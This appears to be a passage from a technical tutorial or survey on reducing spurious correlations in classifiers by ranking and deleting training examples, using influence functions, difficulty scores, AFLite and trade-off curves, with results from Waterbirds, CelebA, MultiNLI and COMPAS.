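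The methods ranked differently on a real dataset of conversations with assistants, about 2–3% of which were toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the whole dataset raised a conversation benchmark score from 38 to 67 and the "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter scored as safest gave the same benchmark score with a rating of 0.8, the best result of any method. Toxic conversations look toxic, so a score that only detects the concept is enough. However, all the ratings are close to zero on a 100-point scale, and keeping only 5% of a dataset also removes most of its other content.

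Ranking training examples by their effect on a classifier's representation of the concept could lead to deleting the wrong ones. In Waterbirds, landbirds on water may teach a network to represent water as well as waterbirds on water do. A ranking by effect on the "water" direction could therefore put the 184 landbirds on water near the top, even though they weaken the shortcut. Comparing only images with the same label would avoid this.

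### Representing a concept and relying on it

Deleting the training images that contributed most to a concept may not remove that concept from the network. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained small image networks on a tenth of ImageNet and fitted probes for two concepts, "snake" and a visual pattern in which fine detail gives way to a smooth area. They used TRAK to rank the training images by their contribution to each probe's predictions, deleted the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000, retrained the networks and fitted new probes.

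The new probes were as accurate as the old ones, even after 10,000 deletions, more than four times the number of snake pictures in the training set. The deleted images may not have included every snake, however. Most images that showed the concept had similar attribution scores, so no small set of images was responsible for it.

The test was lenient in some respects. Konz and colleagues deleted images from the network's training data but not from the probe's, so the new probe could still learn to recognise snakes from features that the network had developed for other things. The probe for the second concept had only 20 validation images, so its accuracy could change only in steps of 5 percentage points. They tested only one type of network and one attribution method.

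*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a network that identifies individual gorillas. Probes could predict an animal's sex from the network's activations with an AUROC of up to 0.91, and leaving any one gorilla out of the probe's training data changed the AUROC by at most 0.016. Probes could predict sex just as well before the network was trained on the gorilla data. A general-purpose vision model had already learned the concept, so deleting gorilla photographs could not have kept the network from encoding it.

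These results don't contradict D3M, because they measure something else. A network *represents* a concept if a probe can read it from the network's activations, and *relies* on the concept if changing it changes the predicted label. Worst-group accuracy is a sign of reliance, and it can improve a lot while the representation stays the same. On Waterbirds, DFR raised it from 57.9% to 89.0% by refitting only the last layer, which leaves all earlier activations unchanged.

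Nolting and colleagues tested whether the network relied on sex by pushing its activations along the sex direction and running the remaining layers. For 24% of the photographs, the closest match among the other gorillas changed to an animal of the opposite sex. Pushes of the same size in random directions did this less than 4% of the time. When choosing examples to delete, φ should therefore be a difference in predictions between groups, not the strength of the concept in the activations. A probe that still works after the deletion doesn't mean the deletion failed.

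### Self-influence

An example's *self-influence*, ∇L(zᵢ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ), estimates how much its own loss would rise if it were left out of training. The value is high when the other examples don't help the model get this one right, so researchers use it to find wrong labels. It also seems suited to finding minority examples, since a waterbird on land goes against what the model learns from the other images.

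Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, found that ordinary self-influence mostly fails to pick out minority examples. On most of their biased datasets, fewer than a quarter of the images it selected were minority examples. A fully trained model makes some use of a waterbird's appearance even when the bird is on land, so the score is less able to single out such images. They got much better precision by computing the score after only five epochs, when the model had learned little besides the shortcut, and by using a loss that made the model more biased.

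They then took the top 100 images in each class, kept those that appeared in three separate runs, and fine-tuned the biased model on them together with some of the remaining data. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 68.7% to 87.6%. On an unbiased version of another dataset, the same procedure lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

This ranking shows which examples to keep. Deleting examples with high self-influence to remove mislabeled ones risks deleting the minority groups as well.

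### Removing an example's effect without retraining

Step 4 of the influence-function derivation predicts how the parameters would shift, so it is possible to apply the shift directly. To "unlearn" a set D of k examples, move the parameters by

θ_new = θ + (1/n) · H⁻¹ · Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ), summed over the examples in D

In *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) chose the examples by setting φ to a bias measure, the average change in the prediction when the concept changes and everything else stays the same. In a small test with coloured digits, the most harmful examples followed the correlation, and the most helpful were exceptions to it.

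Their main method, however, adjusts the last layer instead of deleting training examples. It uses pairs of outside examples that differ in the concept, such as a blond woman and a similar-looking blond man. For hair colour in CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 47.4% to 87.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.9% to 93.4%. It took about three minutes, compared with 7 to 19 hours for the methods that trained a new network.

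On coloured digits, Chen and colleagues raised accuracy from 65.2% to 90.7% by unlearning the harmful training examples, and to 90.4% by using outside pairs. Unlearning could therefore be a quick way to preview a deletion before retraining. It would only be a preview, since the formula assumes a small change, and Chen and colleagues got worse results from adjusting three layers than from adjusting one or two.

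### Why the scores do not simply add up

D3M scores examples one at a time but deletes thousands of them together. It treats the effect of the whole batch as the sum of the individual scores. The rule of deleting every example with a negative Aᵢ follows from this assumption, because removing all the negative scores leaves the highest total.

The effects of deleting several examples are not additive. In the earlier example with five numbers, the predicted effects of removing 10 and 4 are −1.2 and 0, which sum to −1.2, but removing both lowers the mean from 4 to 2, a shift of −2. In this simple model, the predicted sum is (n − k)/n times the actual shift, where n is the number of examples and k is the number deleted. The prediction is therefore 1% too small after deleting 1% of the data and 50% too small after deleting half.

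Redundancy adds to the problem. A model trained without one of the 1,057 waterbirds on water still learns the same shortcut from the other 1,056, so each image may have a score close to zero even though deleting most of them would change the model a great deal.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) measured the error in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and deleted 1,700 groups from each, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the data. Within each dataset, the predicted and actual effects ranked the groups in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. The predictions were usually too small, except for groups whose removal *lowers* the loss on a test example, which is the case that matters for debiasing. They also show that the high correlation isn't guaranteed in general.

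Summed influence scores can fail to predict the effect of deleting a group. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) chose groups of similar examples and deleted them from the training data of several models, including neural networks. On the harder tasks, the rank correlation between summed influence scores and the results of retraining was close to zero. Summed TRAK scores did about as well as summed influence scores. Confounded examples are likely to be similar to one another, so this test is closer to a real deletion than deleting random groups would be.

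Their correction adds a term for every pair of deleted examples. The term is positive when the two examples shift the model in similar ways, as near-duplicates do. For k identical examples, the predicted change in the loss is

−k·b + ½·k²·c

where b is the improvement that a single score promises and c is the strength of the interaction. With invented values of b = 0.001 and c = 0.000001, the two predictions soon part:

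| Deleted | Sum of scores | With interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.10 | −0.095 |
| 500 | −0.50 | −0.375 |
| 1,000 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| 2,000 | −2.00 | 0.00 |

The sum rises with each deletion, but with interactions the benefit peaks at 1,000 deletions and is gone by 2,000. The sum therefore overestimates the benefit here, whereas it underestimated it in the five-number example. Which error is larger will depend on the dataset, and this may explain why Koh and colleagues found no consistent underestimate for deletions that lower the loss. On CelebA age, the rule based on Aᵢ deleted slightly more examples than the best number.

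The correction improved the rank correlation on all six tasks that Heo and colleagues tried, by up to 0.67. They also used it to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B. The model averaged 66.9 over seven benchmarks when the selection allowed for interactions, 63.0 with a random 5% of examples, and 57.3 with the 5% that had the highest individual scores. In a smaller test with handwritten digits, the examples with the highest individual scores came from only a few of the ten classes. A deletion list could be just as lopsided, with hundreds of near-copies of one scene at the top and other confounded images far below.

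Individual positions in a ranking are even less reliable. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) notes that removing a few training examples, or adding a little noise, can change which ones appear most influential. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) warns against treating the estimates as definitive evidence about any single example. Deleting examples in batches and recomputing the scores after each batch would keep the ranking up to date, but TRAK as Jain and colleagues ran it would require training another 100 models each time.

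## Ranking examples by how hard they are to learn

A *difficulty score* is much cheaper than an attribution score. It takes one short training run instead of 100 trained models, and it needs no concept labels. The usual version measures how wrong the model still is about a training example after the first few epochs:

difficulty(x) = ||p(x) − y||

Here p(x) lists the model's probability for each class, and y has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The bars stand for the length of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Researchers often call this score EL2N, for "error L2-norm".

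Suppose the model predicts with 90% probability that a photograph of a gull shows a waterbird. The difference between the prediction and the label is (0.9, 0.1) − (1, 0) = (−0.1, 0.1), so the score is √0.02, or about 0.14. If the model gives a photograph of a duck a 20% probability, the score is √1.28, or about 1.13. The highest possible score is √2, or about 1.41. The training run has to be short because a fully trained network's scores are nearly all close to zero.

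Researchers disagree about which end of this ranking to delete. Some delete the easiest examples, because a shortcut makes examples easy. Others delete the hardest, because a model turns to a shortcut when the core feature is hard to learn. Both approaches have reduced bias in experiments, and the same choice can have opposite effects on different datasets. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* trained networks on 40% of each dataset, chosen by difficulty, and measured worst-group accuracy:

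| Images kept | Waterbirds | CelebA hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest 40% | 74.6% | 38.3% |
| Random 40% | 58.2% | 58.9% |
| Easiest 40% | 30.2% | 79.0% |

### Deleting the easiest examples

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", deletes easy examples without anyone having to name a concept. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it to clean up a set of commonsense questions, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on larger text and image datasets. If a simple classifier can predict an example's label from patterns in other examples, AFLite treats those patterns as likely artifacts of how people collected the data. It works as follows:

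1. Train a model on a small part of the data and set that part aside. Use the model to turn every remaining example into a list of features.
2. Split the remaining examples at random into a training part and a held-out part. Fit a linear classifier to the first and predict the labels of the second. Do this 64 times with new splits.
3. Give each example a *predictability score*, the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
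4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, but only those that score at least 0.75.
5. Return to step 2. Stop when too few examples reach 0.75 to fill a round, or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

For example, a sentence pair that is held out 58 times and classified correctly 55 of those times scores 0.95, so it is a candidate for deletion. Le Bras and colleagues deleted up to 10,000 pairs per round from SNLI, a dataset with the same task as MultiNLI.

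To test whether this reduced bias, they cut SNLI from 550,000 pairs to 182,000 and trained a language model, RoBERTa, on the result. They then tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts. In the pairs they used, the second sentence repeats material from the first but doesn't follow from it:

| Training data | Shared words | Shared run of words | Shared grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
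| All 550,000 pairs | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| AFLite's 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

The random subset is the important comparison because it is the same size as the filtered one. Deleting the most predictable two thirds of the data improved the model, while deleting two thirds at random made it worse. The gains were less consistent on two other sets of diagnostic tests, where training on the filtered data gave scores within about 3 points of training on the full data, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

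With images, losing data hurt accuracy more than filtering helped. Le Bras and colleagues kept 40% of ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-A, photographs that are unusually hard for image classifiers. Their largest network scored 10.4% when trained on the filtered 40%, 8.5% on a random 40%, and 20.6% on all the data. They suggest that deletion harms text models less because those models start from much stronger pretrained representations.

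Le Bras and colleagues also proposed the filtered data as harder benchmarks. After stricter filtering of SNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. This drop is little evidence about bias, because the filter had removed the easy examples from the test data too. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and they acknowledge that the method may delete examples that are easy for legitimate reasons. Some of the remaining labels are also debatable. One remaining pair describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium but is labeled neutral, meaning that he may or may not be giving a speech.

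Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that test sets built against current models guarantee low scores but obscure the abilities a benchmark should measure. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) adds the concern that comparisons between models depend on which model did the filtering. In Le Bras and colleagues' own results, for example, RoBERTa led BERT, an older language model, by 1.3 points on the original SNLI, 5.6 after filtering with RoBERTa's features, and 9.6 after filtering with BERT's. Filtering only the training data and testing on known groups avoids these objections, which concern test sets, but may still delete useful easy examples.

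### Deleting the hardest examples

In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) argue for deleting from the other end of the ranking. They scored every image in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, by its error early in training. Then they drew a vertical line through the middle of each of 100 images from one class (2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set). After training a new network, they drew the same line on every test image of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first.

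When the 100 marked training images were the easiest in their class, the network made almost none of these errors, even with a more prominent line. When the marked images were the hardest, the network misclassified nearly all the test images of the second class. Between these extremes, errors rose faster and faster as the marked images got harder.

The networks' progress during training suggests why. With easy images, the network relied on the line at first but stopped in the second half of training. It had learned to recognise the objects by then, so the line could no longer reduce the loss by much. With hard images, the line remained the easiest way to get the label right, and the network's reliance on it stayed the same or grew.

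Mulchandani and Kim got a similar result with text. They removed every MultiNLI pair that contained a negation word, then added "never" to the end of 100 contradictions, about 0.05% of the training set. They tested the model on pairs from the other two classes that also ended in "never":

| Training data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No negation words | 67.4% |
| "never" added to the 100 easiest contradictions | 55.2% |
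| "never" added to the 100 hardest contradictions | 1.0% |

Easy examples still caused a 12-point drop here, although the paper concludes that they don't contribute to the shortcut. Hard examples caused a much larger drop.

The deletion experiment used CelebA faces, with gender as the label and eyeglasses as the concept. The training set had 5,000 women without glasses, 2,500 men without glasses and 2,500 men with them. Deleting the hardest 10% of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, the worst group. Deleting the easiest 97% of the men with glasses didn't improve it at all. (The 10% would be 250 images, or 2.5% of the training set by these counts, although the paper's main text gives 1%.)

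Label counts alone can't explain this result. No woman in the training set wore glasses, so glasses predicted "man" perfectly before and after both deletions. The formula for independence would have required deleting all 2,500 men with glasses. A concept can therefore keep predicting the label perfectly in the training data but lose much of its effect on the model, if the remaining examples with the concept are easy to classify without it. The result also means that 75 hard examples can do as much harm as 2,500 mixed ones.

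### Weak and strong concepts

In the glasses experiment, Mulchandani and Kim knew which men wore glasses. Whether deletion can work without that knowledge depends on how strong the spurious concept is compared with the core feature. A concept is stronger when it appears in more of a class's examples, takes up more of the image, or varies less between examples.

A strong spurious concept changes the difficulty scores. The network learns it within the first few epochs and then correctly classifies nearly all examples that carry it, including those whose core feature is hard to learn. For example, a half-hidden duck on a lake gets a low difficulty score because of the lake. The hardest waterbirds are then mostly those on land, and deleting them would remove the best evidence against the shortcut.

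A weak spurious concept has little effect on early training, so the examples that carry it can have any difficulty score. The hardest examples in each class then include the confounded examples, which carry the concept and have a core feature that is hard to learn, as well as other hard images. Deleting from the top of the ranking removes both kinds.

Mulchandani and Kim confirmed the difference by drawing lines on randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. When the line was a strong concept, nearly all the marked images fell in the easier half of their class. When it was weak, they were spread evenly across the range of difficulty. Both versions harmed the classifier, which misclassified 58.0% of the second class in the strong case and 13.8% in the weak one.

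| | Weak concept | Strong concept |
|---|---|---|
| Where its carriers fall | evenly over the difficulty scale | mostly among the easier examples |
| Hardest examples | a mixture of groups | mostly minority examples |
| What to delete | the hardest examples in each class | the hardest examples in each majority group |
| Group labels | not needed | needed |
| Datasets in the experiments | CelebA with glasses, Hard ImageNet | Waterbirds, MultiNLI |

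Deleting a small share of the hardest images in each class raised worst-group accuracy in the glasses task and required no concept labels. It also worked on Hard ImageNet, a set of photographs with strong distracting backgrounds. The network had been mistaking dog sleds for skis in that dataset because both appear in snow.

For strong concepts, ranking within a group solves the problem because every image in the group has the concept. Among waterbirds on water, the lake can't explain why the duck is harder than the gull, so the difference mostly reflects the birds. Deleting the hardest examples within the majority groups gave these results:

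| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.8% | 98.1% | 65.9% | 82.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.0% | 93.2% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| Ranked deletion | 90.9% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 81.1% |

It's unclear how much of the Waterbirds gain came from the ranking. Mulchandani and Kim also made the two classes equal in size, which requires deleting at least 2,569 of the 3,682 landbirds, regardless of how hard they are to learn. Random subsampling to equal groups reached 89.1% in the tuned comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, so the ranking may have added little on this dataset. The MultiNLI result is better evidence for the ranking, because random subsampling barely improved on standard training there.

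The strength of the spurious concept also explains some of AFLite's success. When the concept is strong, the most predictable examples are mostly majority examples, so deleting them weakens the correlation. But deleting only the easiest contradictions that contain negation words didn't help in Mulchandani and Kim's MultiNLI test. AFLite probably does better because it deletes much more and recalculates the scores after every round. Once the easiest examples are gone, it reaches examples that are predictable only because of the concept.

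Someone who suspects a particular concept can check which case applies by counting how often it appears in random samples from the easiest and hardest quarters of each class. In MultiNLI, almost half of the examples with the spurious concept are in the easiest quarter of the data and 15% are in the hardest, which indicates that the concept is strong. Without a suspected concept, there is nothing to count, and deleting the hardest examples could remove a minority group without anyone noticing.

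### When the ranking also shifts the classes

The Waterbirds column in the first table fits this account, since keeping the hardest images keeps the minority groups. The CelebA column doesn't, possibly because of how the researchers balanced the classes. They tried to keep equal numbers of blond and non-blond faces, but 40% of CelebA is about 65,000 images, and only about 24,000 faces are blond. Every subset therefore had to include all the blond faces, and the ranking affected only which non-blond faces stayed.

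The hardest non-blond faces are probably those with light brown hair. A classifier trained on them predicts "blond" only on clearer evidence, and blond men may not meet that standard. Training on only the easiest non-blond faces lets it predict "blond" more readily, which would raise accuracy on blond men and lower it on everyone with light brown hair. Average accuracy did fall, from 93.4% with a random subset to 88.0%. The 79.0% may reflect the classifier's boundary between blond and brown hair more than gender.

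A similar shift may explain the results of Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification*. They trained BERT to detect sexist texts, using a dataset in which 87% of the texts were not sexist. After deleting 30% of each class by difficulty, they tested the model on a different dataset. The figures are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes:

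| Sexist texts deleted | Non-sexist texts deleted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 40.5 |
| easiest | easiest | 35.9 |
| hardest | easiest | 36.9 |
| hardest | hardest | 52.8 |
| easiest | hardest | 58.2 |

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues found that many of the easy sexist texts contained shortcuts, such as the phrase "women should". Many of the hard non-sexist texts contained the same kinds of phrases, because people had written them by lightly editing sexist texts. These edited texts are minority examples, so deleting them should strengthen the shortcut, yet the score went up.

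The likely reason is that the original model rarely predicted "sexist" on the new dataset. A classifier that never predicted it would have a macro-F1 of about 34, not far below the original model's 40.5. Deleting the non-sexist texts that most resemble sexist ones makes the model predict "sexist" more often, which raises macro-F1 even if the model still relies on the shortcut. Testing on groups defined by the shortcut phrases could show whether the model relies on the shortcut less or only predicts "sexist" more often.

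### Separating the two kinds of difficulty

The trouble with an ordinary difficulty score is that it combines the difficulty of the concept with that of the core feature. Fazla and Hashemi show mathematically why the concept can dominate early in training. They analyse an idealised, extremely wide network. Let β_c be the strength of the core feature, β_s the strength of the spurious one and α the share of majority examples. The network's margin for an example, meaning its score in favour of the correct label, starts at zero on average and changes at a rate of

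½ [β_c + β_s(2α − 1)] for majority examples

½ [β_c − β_s(2α − 1)] for minority examples

If β_s(2α − 1) is larger than β_c, the second rate is negative, so the network gets worse on minority examples before it gets better. On Waterbirds, where α is 0.95, this happens once the background is more than about 1.11 times as strong as the bird. If it is twice as strong, with β_c = 1 and β_s = 2, the rates are 1.4 and −0.4, and every minority image has a higher early loss than every majority image. The simplest version of the proof assumes that all birds are equally clear, but Fazla and Hashemi also observed the effect in a real network. When they removed the backgrounds from Waterbirds and retrained, the difficulty scores of individual birds changed considerably.

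Their solution is to train two models, one for each kind of difficulty:

1. **Train a biased model.** After each epoch, give every example the weight exp(−loss / median loss). An example with almost no loss gets a weight near 1, and one with four times the median loss gets 0.02. The model therefore concentrates on what it already finds easy, which is mostly the shortcut.
2. **Train a core model.** Freeze the biased model, and add the logarithms of its probabilities to the core model's raw scores before calculating the loss.
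3. **Score every example twice**, by its average loss over the epochs under each model.
4. **Choose what to keep.** Start with the examples that are hard for the biased model, since these are mostly minority examples. Fill the remaining places from the others, according to their core difficulty.

The addition in step 2 removes most of the incentive to learn the shortcut again. Suppose the biased model gives a waterbird on water a 95% probability of being a waterbird. Before the core model has learned anything, the combined loss on that image is −ln 0.95, or 0.05, so it can't fall much further. For a waterbird on land, the biased model might give only 5%, for a loss of 3.0. The core model can reduce that loss only by learning to identify the bird from something other than the background.

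Step 4 gives priority to keeping majority examples with a low core difficulty, because the classifier learns the shortcut from images that pair an easy background with a hard bird. If only a small share of the data will remain, the method instead samples from the whole range of core difficulty, since the easiest birds alone would be too similar to one another.

As a check, Fazla and Hashemi trained a network on images of birds with the backgrounds removed. For the 100 images with the highest core difficulty, its scores closely matched those of the core model, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 (1 would mean the two sets of scores were proportional).

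They then kept 10% of the training images in Waterbirds, MetaShift and two other datasets: handwritten digits with colours that usually match the digit, and UrbanCars, where city cars usually appear against city backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracies:

| Training images | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
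| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Easiest 10% | 39.9% | 0.0% | 53.5% | 35.6% |
| Hardest 10% | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| 10% in balanced groups | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| 10% chosen with two models | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

The two-model method used no group labels, yet it did nearly as well as balanced groups on Waterbirds and as well or better elsewhere. On Waterbirds, keeping the images with the highest ordinary difficulty scores already gave 88.1%. The second model made a much larger difference on MetaShift and UrbanCars, where the hardest 10% did worse than a random 10%. The improvement on Waterbirds came with a drop in average accuracy from 98.0% to 92.8%.

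Training on only the hardest images can fail because some of them are mislabelled or very unusual, and these make up a larger share of a small subset. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* fixed the number of images from each group in Waterbirds and a version of UrbanCars and varied only their difficulty. Choosing the hardest images in each group gave worst-group accuracy no better than choosing at random, and sometimes lower. Leaving out the hardest 3% helped in some very small subsets where keeping the hardest images had failed badly.

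Some difficulty scores are barely related to the concept. The same experiments included scores based on how far an image lies from the centre of its class or cluster in a pretrained network's activations. On the version of UrbanCars where the concept is a nearby object, ranking images by distance from the class centre found minority examples with an average precision of 5.2%, compared with 5.0% for a random order. Deleting examples by such a score is less likely to remove a minority group by accident, but the score is also little help in finding one.

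The choice of 10% probably suited Waterbirds. That is about 480 images, and the dataset has 240 minority images, so a method that found them all could make them half of the new training set. In a dataset with a smaller share of minority examples, keeping the same percentage would leave a training set made up mostly of majority examples.

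## Drawing the trade-off curve and reading its shape

A result at one deletion size, such as training on 10% of Waterbirds, doesn't show whether a smaller deletion would have worked as well or how much of the gain came from the ranking. To find out, researchers retrain at many deletion sizes, repeat this with randomly chosen examples deleted, and plot the results.

### The procedure

1. Rank the training examples.
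2. Choose a grid of values for *k*, starting at zero.
3. At each value, delete the top *k* examples and train a new model from scratch. Do this several times with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the examples.
4. Measure each group's accuracy on held-out examples that had no part in the ranking. From these, calculate average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and Bias@C.
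5. Plot the mean at each *k*, with a band for the spread between seeds.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the control deletions described below.

An evenly spaced grid is simple, and Freese and Theunissen (2026) used one in *Data Pruning*, deleting 1% of the training set at a time on two datasets and 5% at a time on a third. On a very skewed dataset, though, even spacing puts most of the points where the skew changes little. In the food-review example, lowering the share of positive food reviews to 80%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 30% would take 1,000, 1,333, 1,500, 1,600, 1,667 and 1,714 deletions, respectively.

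The number of seeds determines how small a difference the curve can show. If worst-group accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the mean of three runs has a standard error of about 1.2 points and the mean of ten runs about 0.6. More seeds don't reduce the error that comes from a small test group, which is about 2 points for CelebA's 180 blond men. Models tested on the same faces share part of that error, so it affects comparisons between points on one curve less.

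Ten values of *k*, five seeds, one ranking and three controls require training 200 models, plus five with nothing deleted. Updating the original model would be faster than retraining, but *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) found that two ways of doing this didn't work. One continued training for 70 epochs without the spurious examples, as long as the original training had lasted. The other used influence functions to estimate the effect of removing all of those examples. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the spurious pattern about as much as before. These patterns were rare, and the unlearning experiment on coloured digits described earlier went better. Still, a model that shows the bias after an update may lose it when retrained from scratch.

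### Removal curves and trade-off curves

A *trade-off curve* shows the same models as a removal curve, but with accuracy on one axis and bias on the other. The number of deleted examples, *k*, appears only as a label beside each point. While the removal curve shows how many examples must be deleted to reduce bias by a given amount, the trade-off curve shows how much accuracy is lost in the process. It can also include methods that have no *k*, such as reweighting.

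A model on the trade-off plot is *dominated* if another model does at least as well on both accuracy and bias and better on one of them. Someone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to use a dominated model, however they weigh one against the other.

Debiasing can produce dominated models, which have lower overall and worst-group accuracy than the original. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested methods that edit a pretrained model's features, with a language model naming the attributes to remove. On UrbanCars, a linear classifier trained on the unedited features had 81.18% overall accuracy and 38.71% worst-group accuracy. With three kinds of edited features, worst-group accuracy fell to between 3.23% and 11.29%, and overall accuracy also fell. None of these methods deletes training examples, but deletion can also produce dominated models.

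The choice of average affects which points look dominated. In Kumar's resampling experiment on Waterbirds, the minority groups improved a lot while the majority groups lost one to two points each. An average that weights the four groups equally would rise by several points, but one weighted by training share would probably fall slightly, because the majority groups make up 95% of the training set. The axis label therefore needs to include the weighting.

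### The controls

Deleting the top-ranked examples simultaneously changes the size of the dataset, the balance of the groups, and which examples represent each group. Controls separate the effects of these changes.

| Comparison at the same *k* | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Random deletion from the whole set, against no deletion | the loss of data |
| Random deletion from the majority groups, against random deletion from the whole set | the change in group balance |
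| Ranked deletion, against random deletion from the majority groups | the choice of examples within those groups |
| Ranked deletion, against deletion from the bottom of the list | the information in the order |

The third comparison is fair only if the ranking deletes nothing but majority examples, in the same proportions as the control. If the ranking also deletes some minority examples, the control should delete as many random examples from each group as the ranking does. Each seed should use a new random selection, since a single draw might be unusually good or bad.

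Reverse deletion, which removes the easiest examples first, is a simple way to test whether the score's order is informative. If it weren't, deleting from either end would give roughly the same curve. In Mulchandani and Kim's eyeglasses experiment, the two curves were very different because only deleting the hardest examples helped. Deleting examples at random couldn't have shown that the easy ones were nearly harmless.

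Another way to separate the effect of balance from that of dataset size is to vary the group ratio while holding the total number of examples fixed, as Hill and colleagues did. The total must be smaller than the full dataset, because a more balanced set of the same size would need more minority examples than the full dataset contains.

Class balance needs a separate check because a ranking that deletes mostly one class can make the model predict one class less often. As the previous section explained, that alone can raise the score. *DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) found that existing methods for pruning datasets can produce highly biased classifiers. One solution is to delete the same proportion of each class, as Mulchandani and Kim did when they had no group labels. Another is to keep the ranking unchanged and match the random control to it, so that both delete the same number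 of examples from any given class.

The number of training steps also changes with *k* unless someone prevents it. A step is one update of the model on a small batch of examples, so a fixed number of epochs means fewer steps on a smaller dataset. Stopping early can itself improve worst-group accuracy, and stopping too early leaves a model that hasn't learned the core feature. To keep the steps constant, a model that had E epochs on n examples needs

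E × n / (n − *k*) epochs

after *k* deletions. That isn't neutral either, because the model now sees each remaining example more often and has more chances to memorise it. It is worth running a few values of *k* both ways. If the curve keeps its shape, training length probably doesn't explain it.

### D3M on CelebA age

Jain and colleagues drew a removal curve for the CelebA age task, using a training set of 40,000 majority examples (young women and old men) and 10,000 minority examples. They plotted worst-group accuracy against the number of examples deleted, up to about 35,000, with confidence intervals from ten runs. The plot compares deleting examples in the order D3M ranks them, by estimated effect on the worst groups, with deleting at random from the whole set and deleting at random from the majority groups.

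The ranked curve starts at 56.7%, climbs above both random curves, peaks at roughly 10,000 deletions, and then falls. D3M deletes every example with a negative score, which takes it slightly past the peak, to 75.6%. Random deletion from the majority groups balances the groups only after 30,000 deletions. After the first 10,000, majority examples still outnumber minority examples 3 to 1.

The scores predict the fall after the peak. Once the harmful examples are gone, further deletions remove examples that are predicted to help the worst groups. Deletion also shrinks the dataset, which hurts every group.

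The paper's introduction reports that the ranked method deleted "2.4× fewer" examples than balancing, which doesn't quite fit these counts. The ratio of 30,000 to 10,000 is 3, and a factor of 2.4 would mean 12,500 deletions. Both figures could be right if the stopping rule ended deletion at 12,500 and the curve peaked at about 10,000, but the paper doesn't give an exact count. Either way, the ranked method deleted less than half as many examples as balancing.

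Some of the gap between the two methods may come from training length. Jain and colleagues trained every model on this task from random weights for up to five epochs, in batches of 512. Five full epochs take about 490 steps on all 50,000 examples, 390 after 10,000 deletions, and 195 after 30,000, so the balanced model had at most half as many steps as the ranked one. Training both models for the same number of steps would show whether this mattered.

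Their results also make it possible to compare D3M with other methods on a trade-off plot. Balanced accuracy here is the average over the four groups:

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.96% | 56.65% | yes |
| Group subsampling | 77.57% | 68.49% | yes |
| DFR | 80.69% | 70.37% | yes |
| Group DRO | 80.88% | 74.80% | yes |
| Group reweighting | 80.66% | 75.64% | no |
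| D3M without group labels | 80.05% | 75.97% | no |
| D3M | 81.05% | 75.55% | no |

D3M dominates the first four, but the last four are so close together that different seeds could change which of them are dominated. Subsampling and standard training clearly do worse than D3M on both measures.

Balanced accuracy can rise while accuracy falls in some groups. It rose by 3.1 points from standard training to D3M, so the four group accuracies rose by 12.4 points in total. If the same group was worst in every run, that group gained at least 18.9 points, and the other three lost at least 6.5 points combined, or about 2 points each on average. Plotting all four groups would have shown this loss directly.

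### DIVINE on COMPAS

An older example comes from Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *DIVINE*, who used influence functions to find training examples that make a classifier unfair. One of their datasets was COMPAS, records of 5,278 criminal defendants with a label for whether each reoffended within two years. The protected attribute was race, and the model was a logistic regression with seven features. They measured unfairness as

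|TPR₁ − TPR₂| + |TNR₁ − TNR₂|

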